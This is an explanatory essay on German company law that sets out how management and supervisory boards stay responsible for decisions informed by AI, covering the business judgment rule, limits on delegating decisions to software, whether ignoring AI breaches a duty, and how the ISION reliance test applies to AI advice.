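# How corporate boards stay responsible for decisions informed by AI: checking, explaining and recording AI advice, with a focus on Germany

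## How German companies decide, and where AI enters

Company directors mostly base their decisions on material that other people have prepared, such as forecasts, valuations, legal opinions and summaries. AI systems now write or shape some of this material. Germany has no separate rules on how boards may use AI, as the lawyers Nase and Neumann (2026) explain in *Corporate Governance 2026*. Directors' general duties under company law apply, and the human decision-makers remain responsible. What these duties require depends on which body makes the decision and what kind of decision it is.

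### Two boards with separate jobs

A German stock corporation (Aktiengesellschaft, AG) has two boards. The management board (Vorstand) runs the company "on its own responsibility" under section 76(1) of the *Stock Corporation Act* (AktG, 1965). The supervisory board (Aufsichtsrat) monitors the management board (section 111(1)). It also appoints the management board's members for terms of up to five years and can remove them early only for grave cause (section 84). Nobody may sit on both boards. Only natural persons can sit on either, so an AI system cannot be a member.

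Section 111(4) bars the company from transferring management tasks to the supervisory board, but the by-laws or the supervisory board itself must name types of transaction that need its consent. If the supervisory board refuses consent, the management board can put the matter to the shareholders' general meeting, where approval needs three quarters of the votes.

The management board's reports are the supervisory board's main source of knowledge, according to *Zentralisierte Leitungsmacht (Teil 3/4)* (2026), a lecture script by Timo Fest, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Section 90 requires the management board to report on business policy and planning at least once a year and on the course of business at least once a quarter. It must also report on any transaction that could significantly affect profitability or liquidity, if possible early enough for the supervisory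 board to take a position. Outside a crisis, the supervisory board typically meets about four times a year. Its members must work through the reports personally, and section 111(6) forbids them to delegate their tasks.

By default, the members of the management board run the company jointly. In practice, the rules of procedure usually give each member a department, such as finance or production, and keep fundamental questions for the whole board. All members remain responsible despite this division of work. According to FAU's lecture *Zentralisierte Leitungsmacht (Teil 2/4)* (2026), each member must keep watching the other departments and work to understand every item on the board's agenda. A forecast that the finance director's team produces with AI therefore concerns the other members too.

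The limited company (Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung, GmbH), the usual form for small and mid-sized businesses, gives its owners more direct control:

| | Stock corporation (AG) | Limited company (GmbH) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | Management board, on its own responsibility | Managing directors; shareholders can also decide management questions by resolution |
| Supervisory board | Always | Only if the articles provide for one or employee co-determination law requires one |
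| Who appoints and removes the managers | Supervisory board; early removal needs grave cause | Usually the shareholders, who can remove at any time unless the articles say otherwise; above 2,000 employees, the supervisory board, with grave cause |
| Reports to the supervisory board | Regular, and on request | On request only |
| Who decides on a damages claim against a manager | Supervisory board | Shareholders' meeting |

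Managers owe nearly the same duty of care in a GmbH as in an AG. In practice, GmbH managing directors can more often defend themselves by showing that they carried out a lawful shareholders' resolution, because an AG's general meeting decides management questions only in exceptional cases.

### The business judgment rule

Section 93(1) AktG requires management board members to act with "the due care of a prudent manager". The standard is objective, so a director who takes office without knowing the relevant legal rules or business methods must acquire that knowledge and cannot later plead ignorance. FAU does not discuss AI here, but a director who never learned what a forecasting model can and cannot do would probably be treated no more leniently.

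The duty of care concerns how directors act, so a bad result does not by itself show a breach. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, accepted in its 1997 ARAG/Garmenbeck ruling that directors have a zone of business discretion. Parliament then wrote the idea into the statute with effect from November 2005, borrowing from Anglo-American law. It did so through a reform of shareholder litigation, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Unternehmensintegrität und Modernisierung des Anfechtungsrechts (UMAG)*, which added a new second sentence to section 93(1). Under that sentence, known as the business judgment rule, a management board member does not breach their duty if, "in taking an entrepreneurial decision", they could "reasonably assume" that they were acting on adequate information and in the company's best interests.

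An entrepreneurial decision must be a conscious one. A board that lets a claim lapse because nobody noticed the deadline has not made a decision, so it gets no protection. On the prevailing view, the decision must also concern the future and involve some prediction. Buying a competitor or entering a new market easily qualifies.

What counts as adequate information depends on the time available and the cost of gathering more. The test is whether the director believed, when making the decision, that the information was adequate, and whether a reasonable person could have believed this. Lawyers disagree about how strictly courts should apply it. In two GmbH cases, in 2008 and 2013, the Federal Court of Justice seemed to demand that managers gather every conceivable piece of information. Langenbucher (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands*, treats those rulings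 as isolated and sides with the many academic writers who want lighter review. She argues that a board could improve its information almost without end, and that doing so is not always sensible or in the shareholders' interest. Most questions about AI advice concern the adequacy of information, since an AI system can both add to the board's information and introduce errors into it. When expert advice turns out to be wrong, the ISION test, a set of conditions from another Federal Court of Justice ruling, determines whether the director was entitled to rely on it.

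The reference to the company's best interests brings in the duty of loyalty. Directors who pursue special interests, or let considerations unrelated to the business influence their decision, lose the protection even if they were well informed.

A director who meets these conditions has not breached a duty. The rule therefore excludes liability for damages and can protect a management board member against dismissal. It also covers GmbH managing directors and, through section 116 AktG, supervisory board members, for example when they refuse consent to a transaction because they think it commercially unwise.

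### Decisions that the law settles

The business judgment rule does not cover decisions that the law determines. Directors owe the company a duty of legality, which requires them to obey the rules that bind them and to ensure that the company complies with its own legal obligations, from bookkeeping to antitrust, tax and employment law. Within those limits, directors can usually choose among several lawful options, and the choice depends on predictions that nobody can verify at the time. That uncertainty justifies giving them some latitude. Where a statute fixes the answer, a court can check it years later about as well as the directors could beforehand.

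This holds even when the law is unclear. Some lawyers have proposed a "legal judgment rule" that would protect directors who took qualified legal advice on a disputed question, but FAU reports that the overwhelming view is against it. A board's use of the same AI tool can therefore face different levels of scrutiny within one project. If the board asks whether investors will take up a planned share issue, the answer informs a business decision, but the business judgment rule does not protect the board on the question of whether the issue is lawful.

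Acting legally includes following the company's internal procedures. FAU builds a teaching case on a Federal Court of Justice ruling published in 2018. A company's by-laws require the supervisory board's consent for building work worth more than €200,000. The only management board member asks for consent to a €1.4 million renovation, gets no reply, and accepts what looks like a favourable offer. After work starts, the building turns out to be a protected monument, and the cost rises to €6.4 million. However good the original estimate was, the member has breached a duty because the supervisory board never consented. Its silence does not count as consent, and later approval would not have undone the breach.

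### Who has to prove what

Under section 93(2) AktG, directors who breach their duties must compensate the company and are jointly and severally liable. In an AG the supervisory board decides whether to pursue the claim and represents the company in court. Individual shareholders cannot sue in their own right, although the general meeting can appoint a special representative to bring the claim. Creditors who cannot get their money from the company can bring the claim themselves, but in most cases only if the breach was gross. The supervisory board's approval of a measure does not release the management board from liability (section 93(4)).

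Section 93(2) reverses the usual burden of proof. If it is in dispute whether directors exercised due care, "the onus of proof is upon them". According to FAU, the company only has to set out its loss and some conduct that may have been a breach. The director must then show that the conduct was proper, including that it met the conditions of the business judgment rule, one of which is adequate information. By then most defendants have left the company and had to return all their business papers. The limitation period is ten years for companies that were listed at the time of the breach and five years for others. A former director may therefore have to defend a decision based on a forecast from software the company has long since replaced.

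If the company insures a management board member against this risk, the policy must leave the member to bear at least 10 per cent of the damage, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual pay.

Under section 116, supervisory board members owe the same duty of care and carry the same burden of proof as management board members, but the compulsory insurance deductible does not apply to them. Companies rarely pursue claims against them. According to FAU, one reason is that a management board alleging poor supervision would often incriminate itself.

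### The Code and guidance below it

The German Corporate Governance Code also applies to listed companies. A government-appointed body, the Regierungskommission Deutscher Corporate Governance Kodex (Code Commission), maintains it. Unlike statute law, the Code works by "comply or explain", as Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger (2026) point out in *Stellungnahme zum Konsultationsverfahren für die geplante Überarbeitung des Deutschen Corporate Governance Kodex*. Section 161 AktG obliges both boards of a listed company to declare every year whether they have followed the Code's recommendations and, where they have not, which ones and why. Under Recommendation D.1, for example, the supervisory board should adopt rules of procedure. It may do without them if the company discloses this and gives its reasons. The Code also contains "suggestions", which companies can ignore without comment. The declaration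 is a statutory duty, so an untrue one breaks the law even though departing from the Code does not.

The version of 28 April 2022 became the basis for these declarations when the Federal Gazette published it that June. In August 2026 the Code Commission opened a consultation on a shorter text. It said in its press release, *German Corporate Governance Code 2026* (2026), that the text would add no material requirements. The law firm Heuking reports in *More with Less?* (2026) that the draft introduces no new recommendations or suggestions.

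The Code Commission's guidance on AI has less force than the Code, because boards can disregard it without having to declare that they have done so. The Commission published the guidance in September 2025 as a Practical Impulse, *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Aufsichtsrat* (2025), and updated it in March 2026 with *The use of artificial intelligence within the supervisory board* (2026). It describes the Practical Impulse series as a supplementary aid that offers pragmatic proposals within existing law.

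### How AI reaches a board

Sometimes AI only gives a board an idea. Langenbucher's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. Directors read about its results and decide to invest in developing a new drug. They weigh the cost of the predictions being wrong against the possible profit, and the decision is entirely theirs.

A statistical forecast can bear more directly on a board's decision. Langenbucher's companion paper, *KI in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands der Aktiengesellschaft* (2023), describes a bank whose management board is considering replacing branches with online banking. A statistician would test a hypothesis, such as that customers' age is the decisive factor. A machine-learning model instead uses the bank's records of how customers reacted to earlier closures. It groups customers who behaved alike and predicts who would switch banks if more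 branches closed. If all the earlier closures happened in one federal state, the model may fit that state's peculiarities so closely that it predicts badly elsewhere, a fault known as overfitting. Directors would not see this risk in a board paper that shows only the predicted loss of customers.

Boards mostly encounter language models through summaries. Suppose an assistant uses a language model to condense a 300-page pack for a supervisory board meeting into four pages. The full pack says a project will break even in 2029, provided that a permit arrives by March. The summary gives the year but omits the condition. Every sentence in the summary may be accurate, but a member who reads nothing else will misjudge the risk. KPMG Law's *Business Judgement Rule in the use of AI* (2026) warns of a related fault, in which AI tools reach wrong conclusions because they use only fragments of their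 sources.

A recommendation goes further, because it already involves weighing one aim against another. If a manufacturer asks a system to rank three sites for a new plant, the ranking depends on how much low cost counts against, say, distance from customers. The law entrusts that kind of trade-off to the board. The board still votes, but Langenbucher notes that if its members place unusual trust in the system, the AI may already have settled the matter in substance, at least in part.

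AI agents carry out steps themselves. *Corporate Governance 2026*, by Waldhausen, Pellmann and colleagues at the law firm Freshfields (2026), describes systems that negotiate or settle transactions without direct human involvement. When a purchasing agent concludes supply contracts, for example, no director considers the individual contract. The board instead decides whether to deploy the agent and within what limits. That decision is a business judgment requiring due care, and Nase and Neumann add that a company which adopts AI must put controls in place, such as monitoring and documentation. If the agent signs a contract of a type that needs the supervisory board's prior consent, the management board is in much the same position as the director with the €1.4 million renovation.

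In these examples the directors know, or could easily find out, that AI played a part, but often they will not know. Langenbucher observes that AI is already part of daily business in many areas below board level. For example, an analyst might draft a market estimate with a language model, and a division head might copy it into an investment proposal. If the management board adopts the proposal, the figure reaches the supervisory board in the next report under section 90. There is no general legal duty to disclose the use of AI, so the figure may arrive without being labelled as AI-generated.

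German lawyers have traditionally distinguished preparing a decision, which a board may delegate, from making it, which it may not. Langenbucher doubts that this distinction holds, and agrees with earlier writers that shaping a decision inevitably prejudges it. A board decision usually consists of smaller decisions that influence each other, and it is not always clear how the whole would have turned out if one of them had gone differently. This makes it hard to tell, even afterwards, how far an AI-drafted paper had already determined the decision, and the limits on delegation have to work despite that difficulty.

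## How far a board may, or must, use AI

Under German company law, a management board may not delegate its central decisions to software or to anyone else. It must also base its business decisions on adequate information, and some lawyers infer that a board can breach its duties by ignoring a good AI tool. Within these limits, the board has wide discretion over its use of AI.

### What the management board must decide itself

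Section 76(1) AktG frees the management board from instructions by the shareholders or the supervisory board. Lawyers also derive from it a ban on delegating the core of the company's leadership. Langenbucher notes that they usually count planning, steering, organisation, risk management and financing as part of this core, along with tasks that the Act explicitly assigns to the management board, such as reporting to the supervisory board. She adds that nobody has yet defined the core precisely.

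Langenbucher sees the ban's main purpose as making clear who is accountable. Shareholders have entrusted the company to a particular group of people, who may not escape responsibility by passing decisions on. If something goes wrong, there must be an identifiable body to blame.

Employees and outside advisers may still gather information, draft options and carry out the board's decisions, provided that the board selects, instructs and supervises them with care. Lieder (2022), in *From Corporate Governance to Algorithm Governance*, argues that a board may also delegate tasks, and even some decisions, to an AI application. Lieder thinks software's lack of legal capacity does not matter, because the test is whether the directors met their own duties. A bank can therefore let a system approve small loans without a person looking at each one.

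According to Lieder, the prevailing view is that the management board must itself decide whether and how far the company uses AI. In the doctoral thesis *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Aktiengesellschaft*, Windorf (2025) also treats this as a leadership task but ties the board's involvement to the risk. Presumably a translation tool would need far less of the board's attention than a credit-scoring system.

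The supervisory board has similar freedom to use AI. Lieder thinks it may use AI to assess candidates for the management board, design their pay and search the accounts for inconsistencies. Windorf, however, rules out handing an AI system the supervisory board's job of advising the management board.

### From supplying facts to binding the board

The manufacturer choosing among three sites for a new plant shows how a board's share of a decision can shrink as it relies more on AI. At the lowest level of reliance, the AI system only collects facts, such as land prices, wages and typical permit waiting times, while the directors choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Nobody seriously objects to this, and Lieder calls the use of AI to obtain information "definitely not objectionable".

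If the system also ranks the sites, it applies a set of weights that the directors may never have discussed. Telle's doctoral thesis, *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz zur vorbereitenden Unterstützung von Leitungsentscheidungen des Vorstands einer AG* (2023), analyses such a system as a working tool that the board uses before it decides. Telle considers the objections that nobody may be able to trace how the system arrived at its ranking, and that the system, unlike an employee or adviser, cannot be liable for a mistake. Elena Dubovitskaya and Annika Buchholz, whom Langenbucher cites, find the opacity decisive. They hold that a board can be sure of respecting the ban on delegation only if it uses explainable AI. Langenbucher disagrees. She argues that if the ban exists to make clear who is accountable, directors can satisfy it without understanding the code or receiving a technical explanation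 of each result.

Routine adoption is harder to judge. Suppose the board decides on twenty sites over several years and picks the system's first choice every time. Each vote is formally valid, and the directors could have voted differently. But Langenbucher's doubts about separating preparation from decision apply most strongly here, because the more clearly the preparation favours one answer, the more the vote merely repeats the system's proposal.

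She also doubts that teaching directors how algorithms work, as some writers propose, would offset the well-documented tendency to overrate algorithmic advice. Asking questions as a formality does little to help, and neither does directors' intuition, because even experts judge probabilities badly. Strictly separating the preparation of a decision from the decision itself could therefore be unnecessary, or even lead to worse decisions.

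Langenbucher proposes cooperation responsibility (*Kooperationsverantwortung*) instead. Directors respect the ban on delegation if they act carefully and take responsibility for a decision they reached together with an AI system. On this view, they may agree with the system twenty times out of twenty, provided they contribute what it cannot. Langenbucher expects them to deal with situations for which past data are a poor guide, such as a war, a pandemic or a sudden change in customers' preferences. They should also judge unexpected patterns in the output and consider legal and reputational risks that the system leaves out. Sometimes they may contribute by spotting a business opportunity in a development that looks improbable from the data. For the twentieth site, they might ask whether a newly announced tariff changes the ranking.

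KPMG Law's lawyers put more weight on the directors' own business sense. In an interview with Strauss, in *Wenn die KI irrt, haftet trotzdem der Vorstand*, Sabrina Riesenbeck argues that the business judgment rule builds on human judgement, intuition and experience, which AI lacks. Directors therefore may not simply adopt a decision that rests essentially on an AI analysis. They keep the rule's protection only if they assess the result critically and apply their own business experience. Langenbucher would also reject a vote without thought, but she trusts intuition less. If a model predicts demand better than the directors do, requiring them to add their own experience could lead them to replace a good forecast with a worse one. Her approach avoids this by asking them to look for what the model is missing. But a court would then have to assess how well people and software worked together,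 which is harder than checking whether the board voted.

Lawyers agree most readily that a board may not bind itself in advance to follow an AI system. Lieder considers a "blanket self-commitment" to AI results incompatible with the management board's responsibility, and insists that the person responsible must always be able to switch the system off. Langenbucher reasons that leadership decisions depend on context and that nobody can fully anticipate them. If the manufacturer's board resolves that for the next five years it will build wherever the system gives the highest score, it has handed those decisions to the system.

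A board could probably adopt a narrower rule, such as not buying any plot whose estimated clean-up cost exceeds €5 million. It would then have made the trade-off itself, and the system would only estimate the cost. The board should still be able to revoke the rule when circumstances change.

Telle also examines whether an AI recommendation could break a tie. Suppose a four-member management board splits two against two, and under its rules of procedure the option the AI recommends then wins. Section 77(1) AktG forbids rules that let some members overrule the majority, which a tie-break does not do, and a board of this size may give its chair a casting vote. But the chair is personally liable for how they use that vote. If an AI recommendation decides a core question, the board has committed itself to an output it has not yet seen, which is hard to reconcile with Lieder's position.

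Telle also considers corporate groups. Under a domination agreement (*Beherrschungsvertrag*), a parent company may instruct its subsidiary's management board, which must generally comply even if the instruction harms the subsidiary. The parent could in principle order the board to follow an AI system's recommendations. People would still be responsible, because the parent's directors must exercise due care when they give instructions. The subsidiary's directors would also have to check that each resulting step is lawful.

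### AI systems as directors

German law allows only natural persons to sit on either board, which excludes other companies as well as software. Lieder attributes this exclusion to the lack of personal liability and accountability. The government gave a similar reason when it drafted the 1965 Act, saying that the duty to monitor requires a responsible person to act personally. Appointing an AI director would therefore require a change in the law.

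One argument for such a change concerns losses for which nobody is liable. According to Lieder, directors do not answer for individual algorithmic errors if four conditions hold:

- The system works reliably.
- It makes no unlawful decisions.
- There are no conflicts of interest.
- The directors oversee and document how it functions.

If a well-supervised system makes a costly mistake, the company bears the loss. Windorf counts closing such gaps in responsibility as an advantage of letting AI systems become board members, and examines whether they could hold a limited form of membership. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested the broader idea of "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", at least for the most sophisticated ones.

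A further argument for giving AI a board seat is that software has no salary or career to protect. Lieder accepts that AI can bring decisions closer to the company's interests if nobody has set its parameters for their own benefit. Langenbucher's doubts about the final decision could also support giving AI a seat, although she does not draw that conclusion. If the system's proposal has in practice already settled a matter, a seat would at least make the system's influence visible.

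Lieder opposes recognising AI directors. An AI director would first need a way to pay for damage, such as its own fund or compulsory insurance, and the company would presumably have to finance either one. Since directors' liability mainly compensates the company, a company that paid into its AI director's fund would largely be compensating itself. Insurance could spread the loss, but the threat of liability would not make a system with no money of its own more careful.

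The duty of loyalty would not work well either, because it restrains people who have interests of their own. Self-interest could still affect the choice of software. Lieder warns that managers in charge of developing AI might favour experts and designs that benefit themselves. A formal AI director could worsen this by making their choices look neutral.

Lieder also argued in 2022 that existing AI pursues only other people's aims and cannot make value judgements. Technical progress could weaken this argument more easily than the rest of the case. The objection about accountability would remain even if an AI system made better business decisions than any human board.

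Companies that have announced AI executives have given them much less authority than the titles suggest. In 2014 newspapers reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, had given an algorithm called VITAL a board seat with full voting rights. Lieder points out that VITAL was only an observer and adviser to the board, whose members were all natural persons.

Haufe's *KIs als Vorstandsmitglieder* (March 2026) describes two later cases. In August 2022 NetDragon made an AI system called Tang Yu "rotating CEO" of its subsidiary Fujian NetDragon Websoft. Tang Yu's tasks include analysis, process optimisation, decision support and operational work, but it remains unclear whether the system decides anything alone. In September 2022 Dictador, a Polish-based maker of Colombian rum, appointed a robot called Mika as chief executive and put it in charge of projects and communication.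 The company has advertised Mika as free of personal bias and available around the clock, but the president of Dictador Europe says that people still make the major decisions. Haufe concludes that both systems work under human control, and also proposes adding an AI to the management team as an equal member. A German company could let such a system supply analyses during meetings, but could not give it a member's vote.

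### Whether ignoring AI can breach a duty

A board may decide against AI. Langenbucher would let it rule out AI in whole areas if AI adds no identifiable value, there is too little data or the consequences of mistakes would be too serious. A board can also justify refusing AI if a forecast would be useless without an explanation, or if the company cannot control the risk of discrimination. Lieder agrees that the business judgment rule can protect such a choice, but only if the board made it consciously. Directors therefore have good reason at least to consider using AI, even if this does not oblige them to use it.

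A Federal Court of Justice ruling of 14 July 2008 (II ZR 202/07) on the liability of a GmbH's managing director supports the case for a stronger duty. The court held that managing directors have business discretion only if they have carefully established the basis for their decision. They must exhaust all available sources of factual and legal information in the specific situation, weigh the advantages and disadvantages of their options, and take account of recognisable risks.

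Read literally, this would make AI almost compulsory. Most companies can buy access to a capable language model cheaply, so it would count as an available source, and a decision made without it would count as badly informed. The duty would also have no end, because directors could never exhaust a source that may produce something new whenever they ask again. Riesenbeck's colleague Nikolaus Vincent Manthey told Strauss that repeating a question or changing the prompt often produces different results.

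The statute's standard of adequate information is lower. Lieder stresses that the information need not be comprehensive or the best possible, and that a court should ask whether the directors' assessment was justifiable rather than substitute its own.

The ruling and the statute fit together better if "available" depends on the specific situation, as the court's wording allows. A forecasting system that takes three months to install is not available to a board that must answer a takeover offer in ten days. A board would find it harder to defend not using a suitable system that the company already runs. On this reading, the ruling would require AI only where the tool is within reach, suits the question and costs no more than the decision justifies. Boards would still have to prepare carefully, but they would not have to query every product on the market.

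The ruling also fits AI poorly because it concerns sources of information, whereas an AI system often processes information the company already has. A buyer with ten days to examine 40,000 contracts may have every relevant document and still be unable to read them all. Lieder thinks directors facing such large amounts of data and complex calculations will hardly be able to justify not using AI. But he considers a duty to use it exceptional and dependent on the industry standard.

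Opinions differ widely on whether boards must use AI, according to Langenbucher's survey of the literature. Floris Mertens argues for a duty to use it. Holger Fleischer, writing about supervisory boards, thinks a board needs very good reasons not to use AI, and Ulrich Noack takes a similar view. Florian Möslein at first leaned towards a duty but later became more cautious about whether it already exists. Dirk Zetzsche thinks companies are in principle free to decide whether to use AI unless sector-specific rules require it, and he rejects making its use a condition for the business judgment rule.

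Langenbucher takes a middle position. She rejects a general duty, since "AI" covers too many different things. But if the company already has a relevant system, she asks four questions:

- Does the system clearly add value?
- Can it explain its results, or is an explanation unnecessary?
- Do the data promise usable results?
- Are the likely costs of error low enough not to weigh against it?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the board must in principle consult the system. If the answers are mixed, she would ask whether the company could fix the problem, for example by improving the data. She sets a higher threshold for business decisions, where the duty arises only if the board would otherwise lack adequate information. She also sees no duty to query AI routinely as a precaution, or to buy new systems before there is reliable experience with them.

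This fits the statute better than a general duty to use AI, because it starts from what the particular decision requires. Whether a board may or must use AI can therefore change without any change in the law. A tool that was too unreliable to consult in 2023 may now be good enough, and a practice that was unusual then may have become standard.

There is still little evidence of a common standard for boards' use of AI. Waldhausen and colleagues cite a 2026 PwC survey in which only 35% of directors said their boards had integrated AI into their oversight work. The figure does not show what the boards used AI for, and using a language model to summarise meeting papers would not set a standard for using AI to forecast a takeover target's profits.

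Riesenbeck describes a narrower case in which a breach is easier to imagine. If a company regularly uses AI to prepare its monthly figures and analyses, she thinks the board could violate its duties by ignoring them in a decision only because they come from AI. This argument does not depend on any special duty to use AI, since the directors already have the information and can read it at no extra cost. Ignoring it without an objective reason would also be questionable if employees had prepared it by hand.

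In its Practical Impulse of September 2025, the Code Commission wrote cautiously that, under the business judgment rule, it "could in future" matter whether a supervisory board had adequately included AI among its available sources of information. The reference to available sources recalls the 2008 ruling, while "adequately" reflects the statute's milder standard. The wording implies that there is no duty yet, but that a board that does not use AI may increasingly have to give its reasons. The March 2026 version adds that technological change directly concerns the supervisory board's monitoring and advisory role. Waldhausen and colleagues give compatible advice: boards that do not use AI should still put the topic on their agenda, and they should adopt it deliberately, with room to experiment.

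A company can also create its own duty to use AI. Telle considers whether such a duty could arise from the by-laws, the management board's rules of procedure, a director's service contract or an internal AI policy. If the rules of procedure require a forecast from the company's forecasting model before any investment above €10 million, a management board that skips this step breaches them, even if the general law would not have required AI. Boards should therefore be careful about adopting AI policies that they do not expect to follow.

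Directors who breached their duty by not using AI owe damages only if the breach caused a loss. Telle discusses the defence that the same damage would have occurred if they had acted properly. To test this defence, an expert would have to reconstruct what the tool would have produced at the time. Running a newer language model on the old documents may prove little, because its training data could include news of how the investment failed. Archived monthly reports that the board ignored would be much better evidence, so Riesenbeck's scenario is also the one in which a company could most easily prove its claim.

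### Overriding an AI recommendation

Directors who consult an AI system do not have to follow its recommendation, and they must reject it if following it would break the law. Windorf holds that an AI recommendation cannot justify breaking the law, even when doing so is profitable. If a system recommends joining a price-fixing cartel because the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, the board must refuse. It must also reject a method of selecting customers that predicts defaults accurately but discriminates unlawfully.

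When a board may lawfully either follow or reject an AI recommendation, the recommendation is part of the information for its decision. Directors should understand what it proposes and what it assumes before they reject it. The best reason to reject it is usually a relevant fact or aim that was not included in the system's analysis.

Suppose the model at Langenbucher's bank predicts that the bank will lose 3% of its customers if it closes 40 branches. The board keeps eleven of them open because a competitor announced, after the model's data ended, that it would leave those towns. Anyone can check this reason, and it explains why the forecast may be wrong for those branches. Saying that customers there have always been loyal would be a weaker reason, because the model has probably already used the records that show their loyalty. The directors may still be right, but they would need to say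 what they know beyond those records.

Langenbucher warns that directors who simply set their intuition against an AI result are choosing confrontation over cooperation. She points to people's persistent overconfidence and excessive attachment to existing beliefs. However, German law does not forbid intuitive decisions. Lieder thinks the business judgment rule can cover them, but that the rule's other conditions then need particularly thorough examination. A board that overrides a forecast on instinct should therefore make sure it was otherwise well informed and had no special interest in the outcome.

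The board can also correct an assumption and run the model again. The bank's board, for example, could add the competitor's withdrawal and see whether the forecast changes. The test is sensible if the directors settle the new assumption before they see the result and keep the original output. Repeating the query with different prompts until the output supports the board's preferred plan would be a form of opinion shopping. Langenbucher says directors may not obtain expert advice strategically to confirm a course they already favour, and she applies the same reasoning to AI.

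Fear of liability may still lead directors to follow the system. If they override it and the company loses money, they have to prove that they acted with due care even though the files contain the opposite recommendation. Directors who followed the system can at least point to its recommendation. But according to Langenbucher, citing a casual AI query does not exonerate directors unless it is clear that the forecast was repeatable. She thinks it would probably not help them either to argue that people would have decided even worse without the system. Directors should record their reasons for following a major recommendation as carefully as their reasons for rejecting one.

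## Checking whether AI advice is plausible

The ISION test protects directors who relied on wrong advice only if they chose the adviser properly and examined the advice. The Federal Court of Justice set out the test's conditions in a ruling of 20 September 2011 (II ZR 234/09). That case concerned a human adviser, and lawyers disagree about how far the conditions suit an AI system.

### Two cases of wrong advice

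The company in the ISION case wanted to buy a business and pay with its own shares. According to Gärtner (2012), in *BB-Rechtsprechungsreport zur Organhaftung 2010/2011*, it planned to borrow the shares from its majority shareholder and then issue new shares to that shareholder. Instead of paying cash for the new shares, the shareholder would give up its right to get the borrowed shares back.

The court held that a company's own shares cannot count as a contribution in kind, so the shareholder owed the issue price in cash. The shareholder had not paid it and, because of insolvency, no longer could. The company had issued the new shares anyway, in breach of section 93(3) AktG. Its insolvency administrator sued two former management board members and a supervisory board member.

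The two management board members argued that they had misjudged the law through no fault of their own. The court agreed that they lacked the expertise to answer the legal question themselves. But their only advice had come from the supervisory board member, a lawyer whose firm regularly advised the company, and they had followed it without asking questions. The court held them liable. It also held the lawyer liable, because someone with that specialist knowledge should have seen the problem.

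In what Bauer (2022), in *Vorstandshaftung und Expertenrat*, calls the "software start-up" case (14 May 2007, II ZR 48/06), the court dismissed a claim against a managing director who had relied on wrong advice. Managing directors of an insolvent GmbH must stop making payments, and whether this GmbH was insolvent depended on a doubtful accounting question. The managing director asked an auditor, who wrongly concluded that the company was not insolvent, so the managing director continued making payments.

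Lutz Strohn, a judge at the Federal Court of Justice, set out the reasoning behind both rulings in an article. According to Strohn (2012), in *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?*, people who misjudge the law without fault are not negligent, and good advice can make a director's mistake blameless in this sense. Four conditions apply:

- The director gives the adviser a full account of the company's circumstances and the necessary documents.
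- The adviser is independent.
- The adviser has a professional qualification that fits the question.
- The director subjects the advice to a careful plausibility check.

A director who meets these requirements is also not liable for the adviser's negligence. The court held that advisers do not perform the director's duties on the director's behalf, because a lay director only has to obtain advice properly, not know the answer.

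Strohn expects directors to be alert enough to recognise a legal doubt, but AI could make such doubts easier to miss. For example, a board that asks a language model to draft a supply contract may get a tidy text with an exclusivity clause and never think of antitrust law.

### What a plausibility check involves

Strohn considers the plausibility check the most problematic of the four conditions. The courts want to stop directors from hiding behind an opinion that an adviser wrote to please them. If such an opinion were enough, companies would often get no compensation for their losses, and the threat of liability would no longer make directors careful. Directors therefore have to contribute something of their own, for which a court can hold them responsible.

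It is easier to say what fails the check than what passes it. Strohn regards an opinion as implausible if it

- contradicts itself,
- shows no sign that its author considered the rulings of the higher courts,
- is recognisably superficial, or
- favours one of several competing interests without explaining why.

Directors must also read the opinion thoroughly and consider whether they, as lay people, understand the argument and find it convincing. If it runs to several hundred pages, they should ask for a summary, because too much information can leave them less well informed. Oral advice is usually not enough on difficult questions, since people judge a long talk less reliably than a written text. Strohn would allow an exception if the directors face severe time pressure they did not cause.

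Oliver Lange, who heads claims handling at the directors' liability insurer VOV, gives a similar list in a column for Der Aufsichtsrat (2022), a magazine for supervisory board members. He looks for obvious reasons to doubt the advice, such as an adviser who works outside their field or has an interest in the outcome, incomplete facts, or a natural alternative conclusion that the adviser skipped. Members have to follow the reasoning to spot such faults, because they cannot see them from the result alone. If they find a fault, they must question the adviser or get a second opinion.

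AI output can pass some of these tests too easily. A current language model usually writes clearly and can produce a balanced-looking list of pros and cons on any subject. A wrong answer may look exactly like a right one, without the signs of carelessness that often reveal poor human work. Following the reasoning is therefore more useful than judging the presentation. The usefulness of an AI system's own account of its reasoning depends on the methods for explaining models.

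### Disclosure, independence and qualification

**Full disclosure** is more work for the director when the adviser is an AI system. A good lawyer who needs to see a guarantee the director left out will ask for it, but a language model may answer without it. Strohn says directors who wrongly thought some information irrelevant will rarely be excused, and that directors should, if necessary, discuss with the adviser what information is needed. Directors can ask an AI system what else it needs, but someone who knows the company should check its list.

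The board must also be legally allowed to share the documents with the tool. KPMG Law mentions confidentiality and data protection as possible legal reasons against using AI. If a board may not upload the target's customer contracts, it cannot give the tool all the relevant information, and the answer covers only part of the question. Strohn recommends that an expert opinion state the information it is based on, because the director has to prove that the adviser had everything relevant. An AI-drafted paper could do the same by listing the files and data the system used.

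**Independence** in Strohn's sense mainly concerns who wrote the proposal and how the director phrased the question. A law firm that drafted a contract cannot give the independent opinion on it, because it will presumably defend its own work. The same reasoning speaks against letting a model review an investment proposal it wrote. In a new chat, the model no longer sees the first conversation, but it has the same training and may well repeat any mistake.

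In 2012 the court had not yet decided whether a company's own legal department could be independent. Strohn thought that in principle it could, depending on the question. The lawyers are free to answer when the board asks which legal routes it could use to carry out a transaction, but they may feel obliged to approve a route that the board has already chosen and only wants them to justify. They are not independent if they are instructed to reach a particular result.

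Prompts can also be open or loaded. "Explain why €450 million is an attractive price" calls for a defence of the price, while "Estimate the value of this company and list the assumptions that matter most" leaves the result open. A model does not feel pressure as an employee would, but the wording of the prompt can still change its output. An answer to a loaded prompt is therefore weak evidence, however good the model is. Directors who see only the answer cannot tell that the prompt was loaded, so they should ask to see the prompt as well.

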